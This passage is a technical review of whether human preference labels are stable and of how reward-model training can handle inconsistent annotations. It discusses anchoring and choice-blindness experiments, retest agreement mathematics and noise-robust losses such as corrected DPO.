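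The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. A social security number carries no information about keyboards, so the students' valuations must have come partly from the question. The amounts were partly arbitrary, but their order was sensible. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the highly rated wine above the other wine.

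Ariely and colleagues also tested whether the effect wears off with experience. They had 132 people, mostly students, listen to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. They then asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents and a second group whether they would for 50 cents, and did not ask a third group. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times for each length. If a randomly drawn price was higher than theirs, they heard the noise and were paid that price.

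People asked for more money to hear longer noises, with 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. But those who had first considered a price of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. The gap didn't shrink detectably over the nine answers, although participants knew exactly what they were pricing.

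In an ordinary retest, this gap would look like part of people's lasting values. Suppose everyone dislikes the noise equally, but half the group asks for around 40 cents and half for around 60 because of the first question. Each person's answers also vary with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The gap between the halves and the variation in each person's answers each contribute a variance of 100, so the ICC is 0.50. That matches the lower end of the range for willingness to pay in Jorgensen's review, although here the only lasting difference between people came from the experimenter's first question.

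Some parts of these valuations may not have been arbitrary. In a version of the experiment with longer noises and higher stakes, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security number as the initial price. Those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with lower numbers asked for $3.55. But the number had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. The students may have had a stable dislike of the noise but no settled way to put a dollar value on it.

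The difficulty also arises when no money is involved. In another experiment, people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the noise for various lengths of time. To avoid the drink, they tolerated an average of 82 seconds of noise if an initial question mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it mentioned three. Scoring a response out of 100 may be more open to this kind of influence than choosing the better of two responses, because it also requires people to turn a judgment into a number.

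Other constructed preferences fade quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated how desirable they found various features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, then chose between two offers that combined these features. Ratings made just after the choice had shifted in favour of the chosen job. A week later, the ratings no longer differed significantly from the original ones. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

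The students' ratings of how much each feature mattered may have recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance they gave to features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they decided, and was still 4.8 a week later. Simon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such shifts are short-lived.

The arbitrary prices may have lasted longer because people kept pricing similar noises and could build on their previous answers, whereas the students in Simon and colleagues' study gave their final ratings for a new job search, after learning that both original offers had fallen through. But the noise experiments took less than half an hour, so we can't tell from them whether the prices would have lasted a week.

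### Do people discover what they want?

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed a rival to the construction thesis, called the discovered preference hypothesis. As Matthews and colleagues describe it, people's first answers in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive, but their answers become less random as they learn how the task works and what they want. This learning requires repetition, feedback on the consequences of their choices, and a belief that those consequences are real.

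On this view, an inconsistent answer in a first retest may come from someone who has a preference but hasn't yet found out what it is. Evidence that people become more consistent with experience would support this view, if nothing else explains the improvement.

Some market experiments fit this pattern. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency, but reversals persisted when participants could merely trade their bets. Braga and Starmer (2005), whom Matthews and colleagues cite, likewise report that some biases persist unless people suffer a loss from their choice. But penalties for inconsistency give people a reason to make their answers agree even if they have learned nothing about their preferences.

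Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. First-time parents may not know whether they want a heavy or a light pushchair, but parents who have pushed a heavy one for a year probably do.

To test this, they gave 84 students different kinds of experience with annoying sounds, which earned them points towards their pay. Some students only read descriptions of the sounds, and others also heard them. A third group chose between two sounds when one was clearly worse, and a fourth faced real trade-offs between loudness, length and points. Everyone then made 45 choices among new sounds before rating them all.

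Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often the choices contradicted the final ratings. Among students who had only heard sounds beforehand, contradictions fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that preferences stabilised, and did so fastest in students who had faced real trade-offs.

This evidence has two problems. The total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly in any of the planned comparisons between groups. The last choices were also closest in time to the ratings, so memory or a passing mood could make them match better even if no preference had stabilised. Repeating the ratings a week later would have been a better test.

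The students' confidence was also misleading. Those who had practised on easy choices expressed the strongest preferences, and those who had practised on hard ones expressed much weaker preferences, although Hoeffler and Ariely consider these more stable. Confidence predicted repeated choices in several of the retests of choice experiments, but it may predict them poorly after practice on easy examples.

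In a second study, 182 students either chose between two products or just read about them. They then estimated how important each attribute was and gave a range around the estimate. Those who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges (p = 0.055). Hoeffler and Ariely call this greater preference stability, but the width of a range measures how sure people feel at the time, not whether they will give the same answer later. The students were also estimating what mattered to the average student, not to themselves.

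Environmental surveys can rarely provide the feedback that the discovery hypothesis requires. A respondent who chooses a sea wall won't see the beach ten years later. Matthews and colleagues found no improvement in consistency over two retests, and a bias towards options on the left of the card also persisted. They point out that respondents may have lacked the feedback to discover their preferences, or may have constructed them again each time. Lienhoop and Völker (2016) gave people group discussion and time to reflect, but found no significant increase in how much people adjusted their preferences.

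### Discovery or habit?

Even if answers converge, people may just have got used to repeating themselves. One way to test this is to give groups of people different starting points. The gap between the groups should close if people are discovering preferences that don't depend on the starting point, but each group should stay near its own starting point if people are repeating earlier answers.

Suppose one group's first prices are on average 20 cents higher than another's. If everyone moves halfway from their previous price towards their true value with each new answer, and true values are the same on average in both groups, the gap will be below 1 cent by the sixth answer. If people only repeat their first price, the gap will still be 20 cents.

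Ariely and colleagues ran such a test with auctions. They divided 53 students into eight groups. Some groups first considered hearing the noise for a payment of 10 cents, and the others for $1. Members of each group then bid against each other over nine rounds. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. The auctions gave the students repetition, feedback and real consequences.

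Bids within each group tended to move closer together, but the groups that had started with $1 showed no sign of converging with those that had started with 10 cents. Their average payments were 59 cents and 8 cents, respectively. Growing agreement within a single group could therefore be mistaken for the discovery of a true price. Nine rounds may be too few for people to discover one, but the result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis because the students knew the noise well and were playing for money.

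In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a different payment for listening to each one again. Half saw offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half saw the same offers in reverse. For the first noise, 55% accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the third noise, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90.

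The students had become more sensitive to price, as the discovery hypothesis predicts. But the prices they asked for still depended on the first number they had seen. For the third noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for an average of 63 cents, although they had just considered an offer of 10 cents. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for an average of 45 cents. Annotators who become more consistent during a project may likewise be learning what they value, or they may be settling into a rule that depends on which examples they happened to see first.

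### Choice blindness

In a 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues tested how well people know their own choices. People chose between two faces and then explained their choice, but the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one before asking for the explanation. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. This is called choice blindness.

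Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to preference annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset. For ten of the pairs, after making their choice, the workers saw one response again under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one, and they explained why they had selected it. In four of these ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or say whether the one shown had been A or B.

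The workers pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% went undetected. Wu's 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 cases as independent. If every worker had been equally likely to point out each swap, about 34 of the 50 would have let all four pass. Instead, 39 did, which suggests that some workers were more alert than others and that the interval is somewhat too narrow.

Wu then used language models to classify each explanation by the response it fitted, checked the results by hand, and had additional models review some of them.

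| Type of explanation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 explanations that fitted the rejected response are the clearest cases of choice blindness. One worker had chosen a response saying that Lucifer is called the "morning star" because people associated the planet Venus with the Devil. The response swapped in for it described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The worker praised this second response for being specific and accurate.

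But more explanations fitted the response the worker had originally chosen. Wu interprets these as a sign of implicit memory, but the workers may instead have consciously remembered their choice and written about it without reading the page closely. Either way, they still had their original reasons after the swap, which is evidence against the idea that they had no preference after choosing. The vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from someone with a firm preference or none.

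"Undetected" also covers people who noticed something but didn't object. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly wrote that this wasn't the response they had selected. Nine workers never wrote this but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Counting them and the 11 who objected at least once, 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps. An online worker who suspects a technical fault may find it easier to write a sentence and move on than to report it.

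The workers had little reason to remember their choices, since the choices had no consequences and they compared 20 pairs of unfamiliar texts. Many pairs may also have been close in quality. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Someone who finds two responses about equally good could sincerely defend either one.

Wu's experiment tested whether workers would notice a false statement about an earlier choice, not whether they would choose differently when asked again. They made their choices before the swap, and a normal annotation project would have recorded those choices correctly. The results therefore give more reason to distrust written explanations as a check on labels than to distrust the labels.

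Other experiments come closer to showing that preferences change. Wu cites one in which false feedback about people's preferences between faces affected their later choices, and another in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. To test this in annotation, researchers could show workers the same pairs again a few days later. If the false feedback changed their preferences, workers should switch to the other response more often on swapped pairs than on pairs where they had seen their real choice.

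## Can repeated answers show which explanation is right?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68% of the time when they judged a pair of answers again. Leaving ties aside, at least three very different datasets could produce that rate:

| Dataset | How annotators choose |
|---|---|
| Uniform | On every pair, they pick their usual favourite 80% of the time |
| Split | On 36% of pairs they always make the same choice, and on the other 64% they pick at random |
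| Session | They settle on an answer in each session, keep to it until the session ends, and form a new one next time |

The formula for repeated choices gives 68% agreement in both the uniform and the split datasets. In the session dataset, agreement is 100% within a session. Between sessions, it is 68% if, for example, each session produces the usual favourite 80% of the time.

Random error around real preferences could produce the uniform dataset, and a mix of firm preferences and indifference could produce the split one. Constructed preferences might produce the session dataset.

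### Asking a third and a fourth time

Asking each question three times produces the same rate of unanimous answers in both datasets. Three independent answers all agree 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the time in the uniform dataset and 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 52% of the time in the split dataset.

This isn't a coincidence. If $p$ is the chance of choosing A and $v = p(1-p)$, then

$$P(\text{two agree}) = 1 - 2v, \qquad P(\text{three agree}) = 1 - 3v$$

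Over a whole dataset, both rates depend only on the average of $v$, which is 0.16 in both cases. Anyone who knows the first rate can therefore calculate the second. The same holds when the three answers come from interchangeable people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each pair, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. This implies that all three should agree on 57.1% of pairs, and the paper reports 57.8%.

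A fourth answer adds some information. The chance that all four agree is $1 - 4v + 2v^2$, so its average across pairs depends on how much $v$ varies between them, as well as on the average $v$.

| Independent answers | Uniform | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two agree | 68% | 68% |
| Three agree | 52% | 52% |
| Four agree | 41% | 44% |
| Four divide two against two | 15% | 24% |

A study would need about 2,300 pairs, each judged four times, for an 80% chance of telling 41% from 44%. A study that instead counted how often the four judgments split two to two would need only about 150 pairs.

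Real data will probably fall in between, where four answers per pair are not enough to tell the explanations apart. Suppose that in one dataset, annotators pick their favourite 80% of the time on half the pairs, always make the same choice on 18%, and choose at random on 32%. In another, they always make the same choice on 22% of pairs and pick their favourite 71% of the time on the rest. Every possible set of four answers is equally common in both datasets.

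Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved a general limit of this kind. With $t$ answers per item, researchers can learn only the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^t$, however many items they have. For some datasets, even the best estimate of how $p$ is distributed is off by more than $1/(4t)$ on average, or about 6 percentage points with four answers.

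Even knowing every $p$ exactly would not reveal the cause. If each new session leads to the usual favourite 80% of the time, answers from any number of separate sessions look just like the uniform dataset.

The calculations also assume that asking a question doesn't change later answers to it. In an experiment on repeated choices under risk, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that the vast majority of people made at most one "mistaken" choice by the fifth time they faced the same options. If annotators learn in this way, their fourth and fifth answers will agree more often than their first and second, and the formulas above won't apply.

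### How accurate could a model be?

The two datasets put different limits on a reward model's accuracy. Even with complete information about every annotator's tendencies, a model predicting new labels for the uniform dataset would be right 80% of the time at best, by always choosing the favourite. In the split dataset, it would be right on the firm pairs, which make up 36% of the total, and on half of the others, or 68% of the time overall. A developer whose model reaches 68% should therefore keep trying to improve it only if the dataset is uniform.

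These are the two extremes. For any agreement rate $a$ of at least one half, the best possible accuracy on a single fresh label lies between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

In the session dataset, a model that has seen an earlier label from the same session could be right every time by copying it, but its accuracy would drop when the annotator came back on another day. Testing a model on labels from the same sessions as its training data could therefore make it look much better than it is.

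The research-report study treats its 71.4% agreement between experts as an upper bound on accuracy. This bound is correct only if the experts' choices follow the split pattern. If their labels are independent draws from the same probabilities, the bound could be as high as 83% for a single expert's label and 92% for the majority label of three experts. The study's model reached 65.7%, so it may have had a lot of room to improve.

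### Twenty answers to the same question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated moral questions many more times. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In their larger study, 52 people completed at least five of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order, so each person could answer the same question up to 20 times.

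On three easy comparisons, people chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time. On three controversial ones, the average was 86% to 88%, but people varied widely. The table combines the controversial comparisons. (The counts add up to 55 people per comparison instead of 52, so the shares are approximate.)

| How often someone chose their usual patient | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Always | 35% |
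| 80–99% of the time | 40% |
| 60–79% | 18% |
| 50–59% | 7% |

Neither extreme fits the results. If everyone had chosen their usual patient 87% of the time, only about 6% of people would have been perfectly consistent over 20 answers, and 25% over ten. If people had either firm preferences or none, very few would have fallen between 80% and 99% consistency, because someone who picks at random reaches 80% only about 1% of the time over 20 answers and 11% over ten.

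The kidney data also give some evidence about why people changed their answers. Simple slips seem rare, since people almost never changed their answers on the easy comparisons. People also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the controversial comparisons, people were more consistent when the two patients differed more in value by the person's own estimated standards (rank correlation 0.54).

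Boerstler and colleagues point out that this pattern fits indifference as well as difficulty. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose differently on different days while following the same principles.

### Did people's standards change between sessions?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons. The figure was 88.6% for a simulated person who always followed one rule. The researchers take the gap as evidence that real people changed how they decided.

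But the simulated person never made an error. A person with fixed standards who sometimes misjudges close cases would also give each session's model slightly different data, which would lower the agreement. A fairer comparison would add errors to the simulated answers at the rate found in the repeated questions.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence of change. It reports a similar study and analyses data from 404 people who completed at least three of up to five sessions. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Independent errors that were equally common in every session would not produce this decline, so some people's standards probably drifted, although the effect is small.

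About half the participants also relied on fewer features of the patients as the study went on. This could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired and had started taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

They are less careful when they argue that, since instability was more common on difficult comparisons, it isn't just random noise. The Bradley-Terry model, in which changed answers come from random error, also predicts more changes on close comparisons. Their measure of difficulty may also exaggerate the link, because it uses weights estimated from each person's choices. Erratic choices shrink those weights, which makes every comparison look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size.

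Detecting the session pattern requires repeating questions both within and between sessions, and both studies did this. But their main measure of stability pools all the repeats. Calculating separate agreement rates within and between sessions would be a direct test and require no new data.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Other tests need new data, but most of them would be easy to add to a retest.

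| Test | If the cause is random error | If the cause is indifference | If the preference is constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a tie option | Switches between A and B remain | Ties replace most switches, on the same pairs each time | Switches remain, and ties may come and go |
| Ask about confidence | Low on close pairs, but possibly high after a slip | Low on pairs where the choice changes | Possibly high on answers that later change |
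| Record response time | Changed answers are quick if careless, slow if the pair is close | Quick if people know they don't mind | Slow at first, then quick within the session |
| Slightly improve one response | The favourite usually still wins | The improved response wins | Depends on whether the change catches attention |
| Repeat at once and after weeks | Similar agreement both times | Similar agreement, unless people break ties by habit | High agreement at once, lower later |
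| Change the wording or order | No consistent shift | Order may decide, but wording shouldn't | Wording shifts many people the same way |

No single row is decisive. A tie option, for instance, is ambiguous if it covers both indifference and inner conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate the two with versions of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will spare only one side. Most people wouldn't care whether it spared an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They could be just as undecided between their mother and 1,000 strangers because they care deeply about both. A form could offer "equally good" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

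The memory study allowed ties, so a forced choice can't explain its 68% figure. But that figure doesn't separate changes to a tie from switches to the other answer. Many changes to a tie would suggest weak preferences. Indifference would not easily explain many switches from "much better" to the opposite side.

Its confidence data are more informative. People repeated 73.9% of the choices in which they had called one answer much better. If they had either a firm preference or none on each pair, they must have chosen at random on about half of these pairs, and it would be odd to call an answer much better while having no preference. Real preferences with some error fit the data better, as do preferences that feel strong at the time but don't last. However, there were only 46 such choices, so the share of random ones is very uncertain.

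Response times mainly help rule out haste. On the three controversial kidney comparisons, people took an average of 11.4 to 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 to 10.0 seconds when they made it. Careless clicking should have produced the opposite pattern. But people may slow down because two options are close, because they feel torn or because they are working out a preference, and the longer times don't show which of these explanations is right.

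The small-improvement test works best when researchers improve A for some annotators and B for others. Suppose annotators prefer A but make errors, so they choose it over B 80% of the time before any improvement. If the improvement adds 0.5 to a response's Bradley-Terry score, they will choose A 87% of the time when A is improved and 71% when B is. People who are indifferent and make no errors will always choose A when it is improved and never when B is. People who find the responses incomparable and pick at random will choose A about half the time in both cases.

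Comparing immediate and delayed repeats is the most direct way to test whether preferences form afresh in each session, but annotators' memory of their earlier answers can produce the same result. Researchers could avoid this problem by using new pairs that involve the same trade-off, such as several choices between a precise but cold response and a warm but vague one. An annotator who has warmth in mind on Monday should choose the warm response in most of Monday's pairs, but perhaps not in Thursday's. Random error wouldn't link the choices within a day, and annotators can't remember answers to pairs they haven't seen before.

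This test wouldn't show why the day matters. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes response error from state-dependent utility, where a person's preferences actually depend on their situation. For example, someone who is ill on Monday may have good reason to value warmth that day.

People change their scores even when the wording stays the same, so a test of wording needs a control group that sees the same wording twice. Only changes beyond those in the control group can be due to the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret changes of more than 30 points between reworded requests as a sign of constructed preferences. But for the requests about finding weaknesses in an app, for example, the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, which is what random error would produce.

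Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded requests. The average scores shifted by 17.7 points, and the shift was significant for one pair. A shift in one direction is better evidence of a wording effect, but the results are hard to reconcile. The reported spread implies that one pair's average moved by about 26 points, yet only about 13% of participants (two people) changed any score by 15 points or more.

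### Reading causes from two kinds of agreement

*Consistency is Key* proposes a way to infer why labels vary from ordinary repeat labels. It reviewed 56 papers that reported self-agreement, more than half of them about machine translation. Most used self-agreement as a quality check, and none considered that inconsistency might be informative. The paper suggests combining self-agreement with agreement between people, and interprets the four combinations as follows. The percentages show the share of texts in the paper's own experiment that fell into each.

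| | People agree with each other | People disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent over time | Straightforward text (40%) | Subjective text (14.5%) |
| Inconsistent over time | Systematic errors or changing values (9%) | Ambiguous or difficult text, or poor work (36.5%) |

To check the scheme, two researchers with expertise in language technology labelled each text as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. These labels were not significantly related to the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.26). The scheme also did not separate the tasks in the way the researchers had predicted. They expected judgments of offensiveness and sentiment to be more subjective than two linguistic tasks, but self-agreement was highest for a linguistic task (80.5%) and lowest for sentiment (69.2%).

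This check was too weak to show that the scheme is wrong. The two experts barely agreed with each other on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47). The researchers had also chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so clear-cut cases were probably scarce. With 16 annotators, self-agreement on a single text has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Chance could explain nearly half of the variation between texts, so many of them may have been placed in the wrong cell.

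The scheme can distinguish texts that people disagree about from texts that leave each person unsure. But even with better data, it couldn't separate random error on close cases, indifference and constructed preferences, because all three would put a text in the cell for ambiguous or difficult texts.

The experiment is evidence against blaming the inconsistent answers on a few careless workers. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

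### Sorting changed scores by their content

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to identify causes case by case. For each of the 44 PRISM exchanges that someone had scored inconsistently, they coded five features, including the type of content, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then used their judgment to combine these features into a classification.

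| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement failure | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as greetings | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers defined the categories partly by content, so content type alone predicts most of the classifications. Without looking at the scores, a reader could call every generic or factual case a non-attitude and every other case a constructed preference, and match 38 of the 44 classifications.

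The method also makes careless scoring hard to detect. The researchers call a case a measurement failure when someone gives a fairly high score to an obviously bad reply, such as one that merely repeats the user's message. But if someone skims a good factual answer and gives it 15 points, they classify the case as a non-attitude. The count of four measurement failures out of 44 is therefore probably too low.

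Nobody classified the exchanges that people scored consistently. If people scored repeated greetings consistently 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would look more like occasional slips than a lack of any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical.

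Their formal model has a related problem. It assumes that a person with a genuine preference will almost always repeat their answer, and that agreement near 50% probably indicates non-attitudes. But someone who leans towards A and chooses it 60% of the time will repeat a choice only 52% of the time. A low repeat rate could therefore come from many people having weak preferences as easily as from people having no preference.

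A stronger version of the study would take a random sample of repeated exchanges, both consistent and inconsistent, and have coders classify them without seeing the scores. The researchers could then ask the original raters to score the exchanges again. If people have non-attitudes about greetings, their old scores should not help predict their new ones. If careless reading caused the inconsistent scores, asking people to reread the reply before scoring it should bring most of them back to their usual score.

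## What should a reward model do if the inconsistency is random error?

If annotators change their answers because of random error, they still prefer one response in each pair, but some of their labels record the other one. Developers want the reward model to give the scores it would have given if trained on error-free labels. Whether they need a special method for this depends on the kind of error.

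Ordinary Bradley-Terry training allows for errors that are common when two responses have similar scores and rare when their scores are far apart. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) makes this assumption about each annotator's choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score separately. A reward model predicts scores from features of the text, so errors can cancel across many pairs with similar features.

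Slips are different, because an annotator can click the wrong button however large the gap is. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, and $p$ is the chance of choosing A without slips, annotators choose A with probability

$$q = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p$$

If random error flips 20% of preference labels, even a terrible response wins a fifth of its comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model can fit these labels only by shrinking the reward gaps between responses. A true gap of 3 becomes 1.22, and no fitted gap can exceed 1.39.

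The better response still scores higher, which Sun and colleagues argue is enough for picking the best of several answers. But the size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning, which balances reward against staying close to the original model. If the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by 20, while a gap of 1.22 multiplies them by 3.4. A smaller weight increases both factors and the difference between them. Rescaling all the scores wouldn't fix this, because random error shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

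### Estimating the flip rate from a retest

Suppose annotators have a firm preference on every pair and each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Two labels match if neither or both flip, so agreement is $a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, and

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The 68% agreement in the memory study implies a flip rate of (1 − √0.36) / 2 = 20%, the top of the 5% to 20% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for most real annotation. But the study's wider confidence interval for agreement, 52% to 84%, implies a flip rate anywhere from 9% to 40%.

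Psychologists use the same calculation in true-and-error models. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a block of questions, and that errors are independent and equally likely whichever option the person prefers. Switches from A to B should then be as common as switches from B to A, which researchers can check.

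Repeats from different sessions can give a badly wrong error rate. In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, a person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, choosing A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other twelve. Repeats within blocks imply no errors. Answers from two randomly chosen blocks differ about half the time, which would suggest pure noise. Birnbaum also reports real people who reversed all 20 of their choices between blocks, which independent errors would almost never produce. Repeats within a session avoid this problem, but people may remember their first answer, which can make the estimated rate too low.

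There is also a risk of counting the same errors twice. Bradley-Terry errors lower retest agreement too, so the formula attributes them to slips. With both kinds of error,

$$2a - 1 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)^2 \times \text{average of } (2p - 1)^2$$

If every pair had a gap of 2, agreement of 68% would imply a slip rate of 10.6%, not 20%. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on the slip rate for a Bradley-Terry model.

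Repeating pairs with an obvious winner gives a better estimate of the slip rate, because nearly all errors on those pairs should be slips. If annotators agree with themselves on 96% of them, the slip rate is about 2%. Slips were rare on the easy comparisons in the kidney study, so a 20% correction would probably be far too strong, even if hurried annotators slip more often.

### Label smoothing and the corrected loss

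Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. If $\Delta$ is the score of the response marked as better minus the score of the other, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\ell(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Label smoothing mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

This discourages extreme scores based on a single label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the opposite loss and rescale the result:

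$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

They developed this loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, but they show that it also works for reward models.

Suppose a reward model scores the better response 2 points higher. The ordinary loss for a correct label is then 0.13. If 20% of labels are flipped ($\varepsilon$ = 0.2), the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

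The table shows the gaps that each loss would produce with unlimited data and 20% flips.

| True gap | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 3 |

Smoothing makes the shrinkage worse, because it treats the labels as if another 20% had flipped. When data are limited, it may still help by stopping a model from memorising wrong labels.

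Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods on film reviews, with an automatic sentiment score as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels, trained reward models on them, and used those to train a language model. Its reviews earned an average reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. This was a favourable test, because the flips followed the assumed pattern exactly and the researchers knew the rate.

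They didn't know the error rate for real human labels, so they tried values from 10% to 40% in DPO and got the best results with 10%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, win rates improved over the starting model by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with ordinary DPO, and 39% with smoothing.

### What if the rate is wrong?

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 20%. At a true score gap of 2, annotators choose the better response 80.5% of the time. If 20% of labels were flipped, that share could not exceed 80%, so no finite gap fits the data and training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, a true gap of 2 is estimated as 1.30, which is closer than the estimate of 0.99 without any correction.

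Even with the right error rate, the corrected loss has no lower limit, so a model that memorises individual labels can keep reducing it by widening the gaps between scores. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds. In practice, developers would need to limit the scores or stop training early.

A safer option may be to include the flips in the predicted probability and use the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)]$, which never falls below zero. Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss biased because its average differs from the loss on clean labels. But with the right flip rate $\varepsilon$ and enough data, the same scores minimise both.

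### Which annotators are reliable?

A single flip rate implies that careful and careless annotators make errors equally often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the scores. One remedy is to multiply the score gap by a separate number for each annotator, with larger numbers for annotators whose choices follow the scores more closely.

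In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose two annotators who are right 90% of the time choose A, and three who are right 60% of the time choose B. A majority vote gives B, but if A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 96%.

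*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that existing methods of estimating annotation quality are hard to apply to preference data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies Dawid and Skene's method to two preference datasets. In one, with 227 annotators and 10,461 pairs, average reliability was 0.65 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.33. The lowest scores mostly belonged to annotators who gave very few labels, so those scores are weak evidence of how careful the annotators were. The other dataset didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each label's position in the list as if it were a person.

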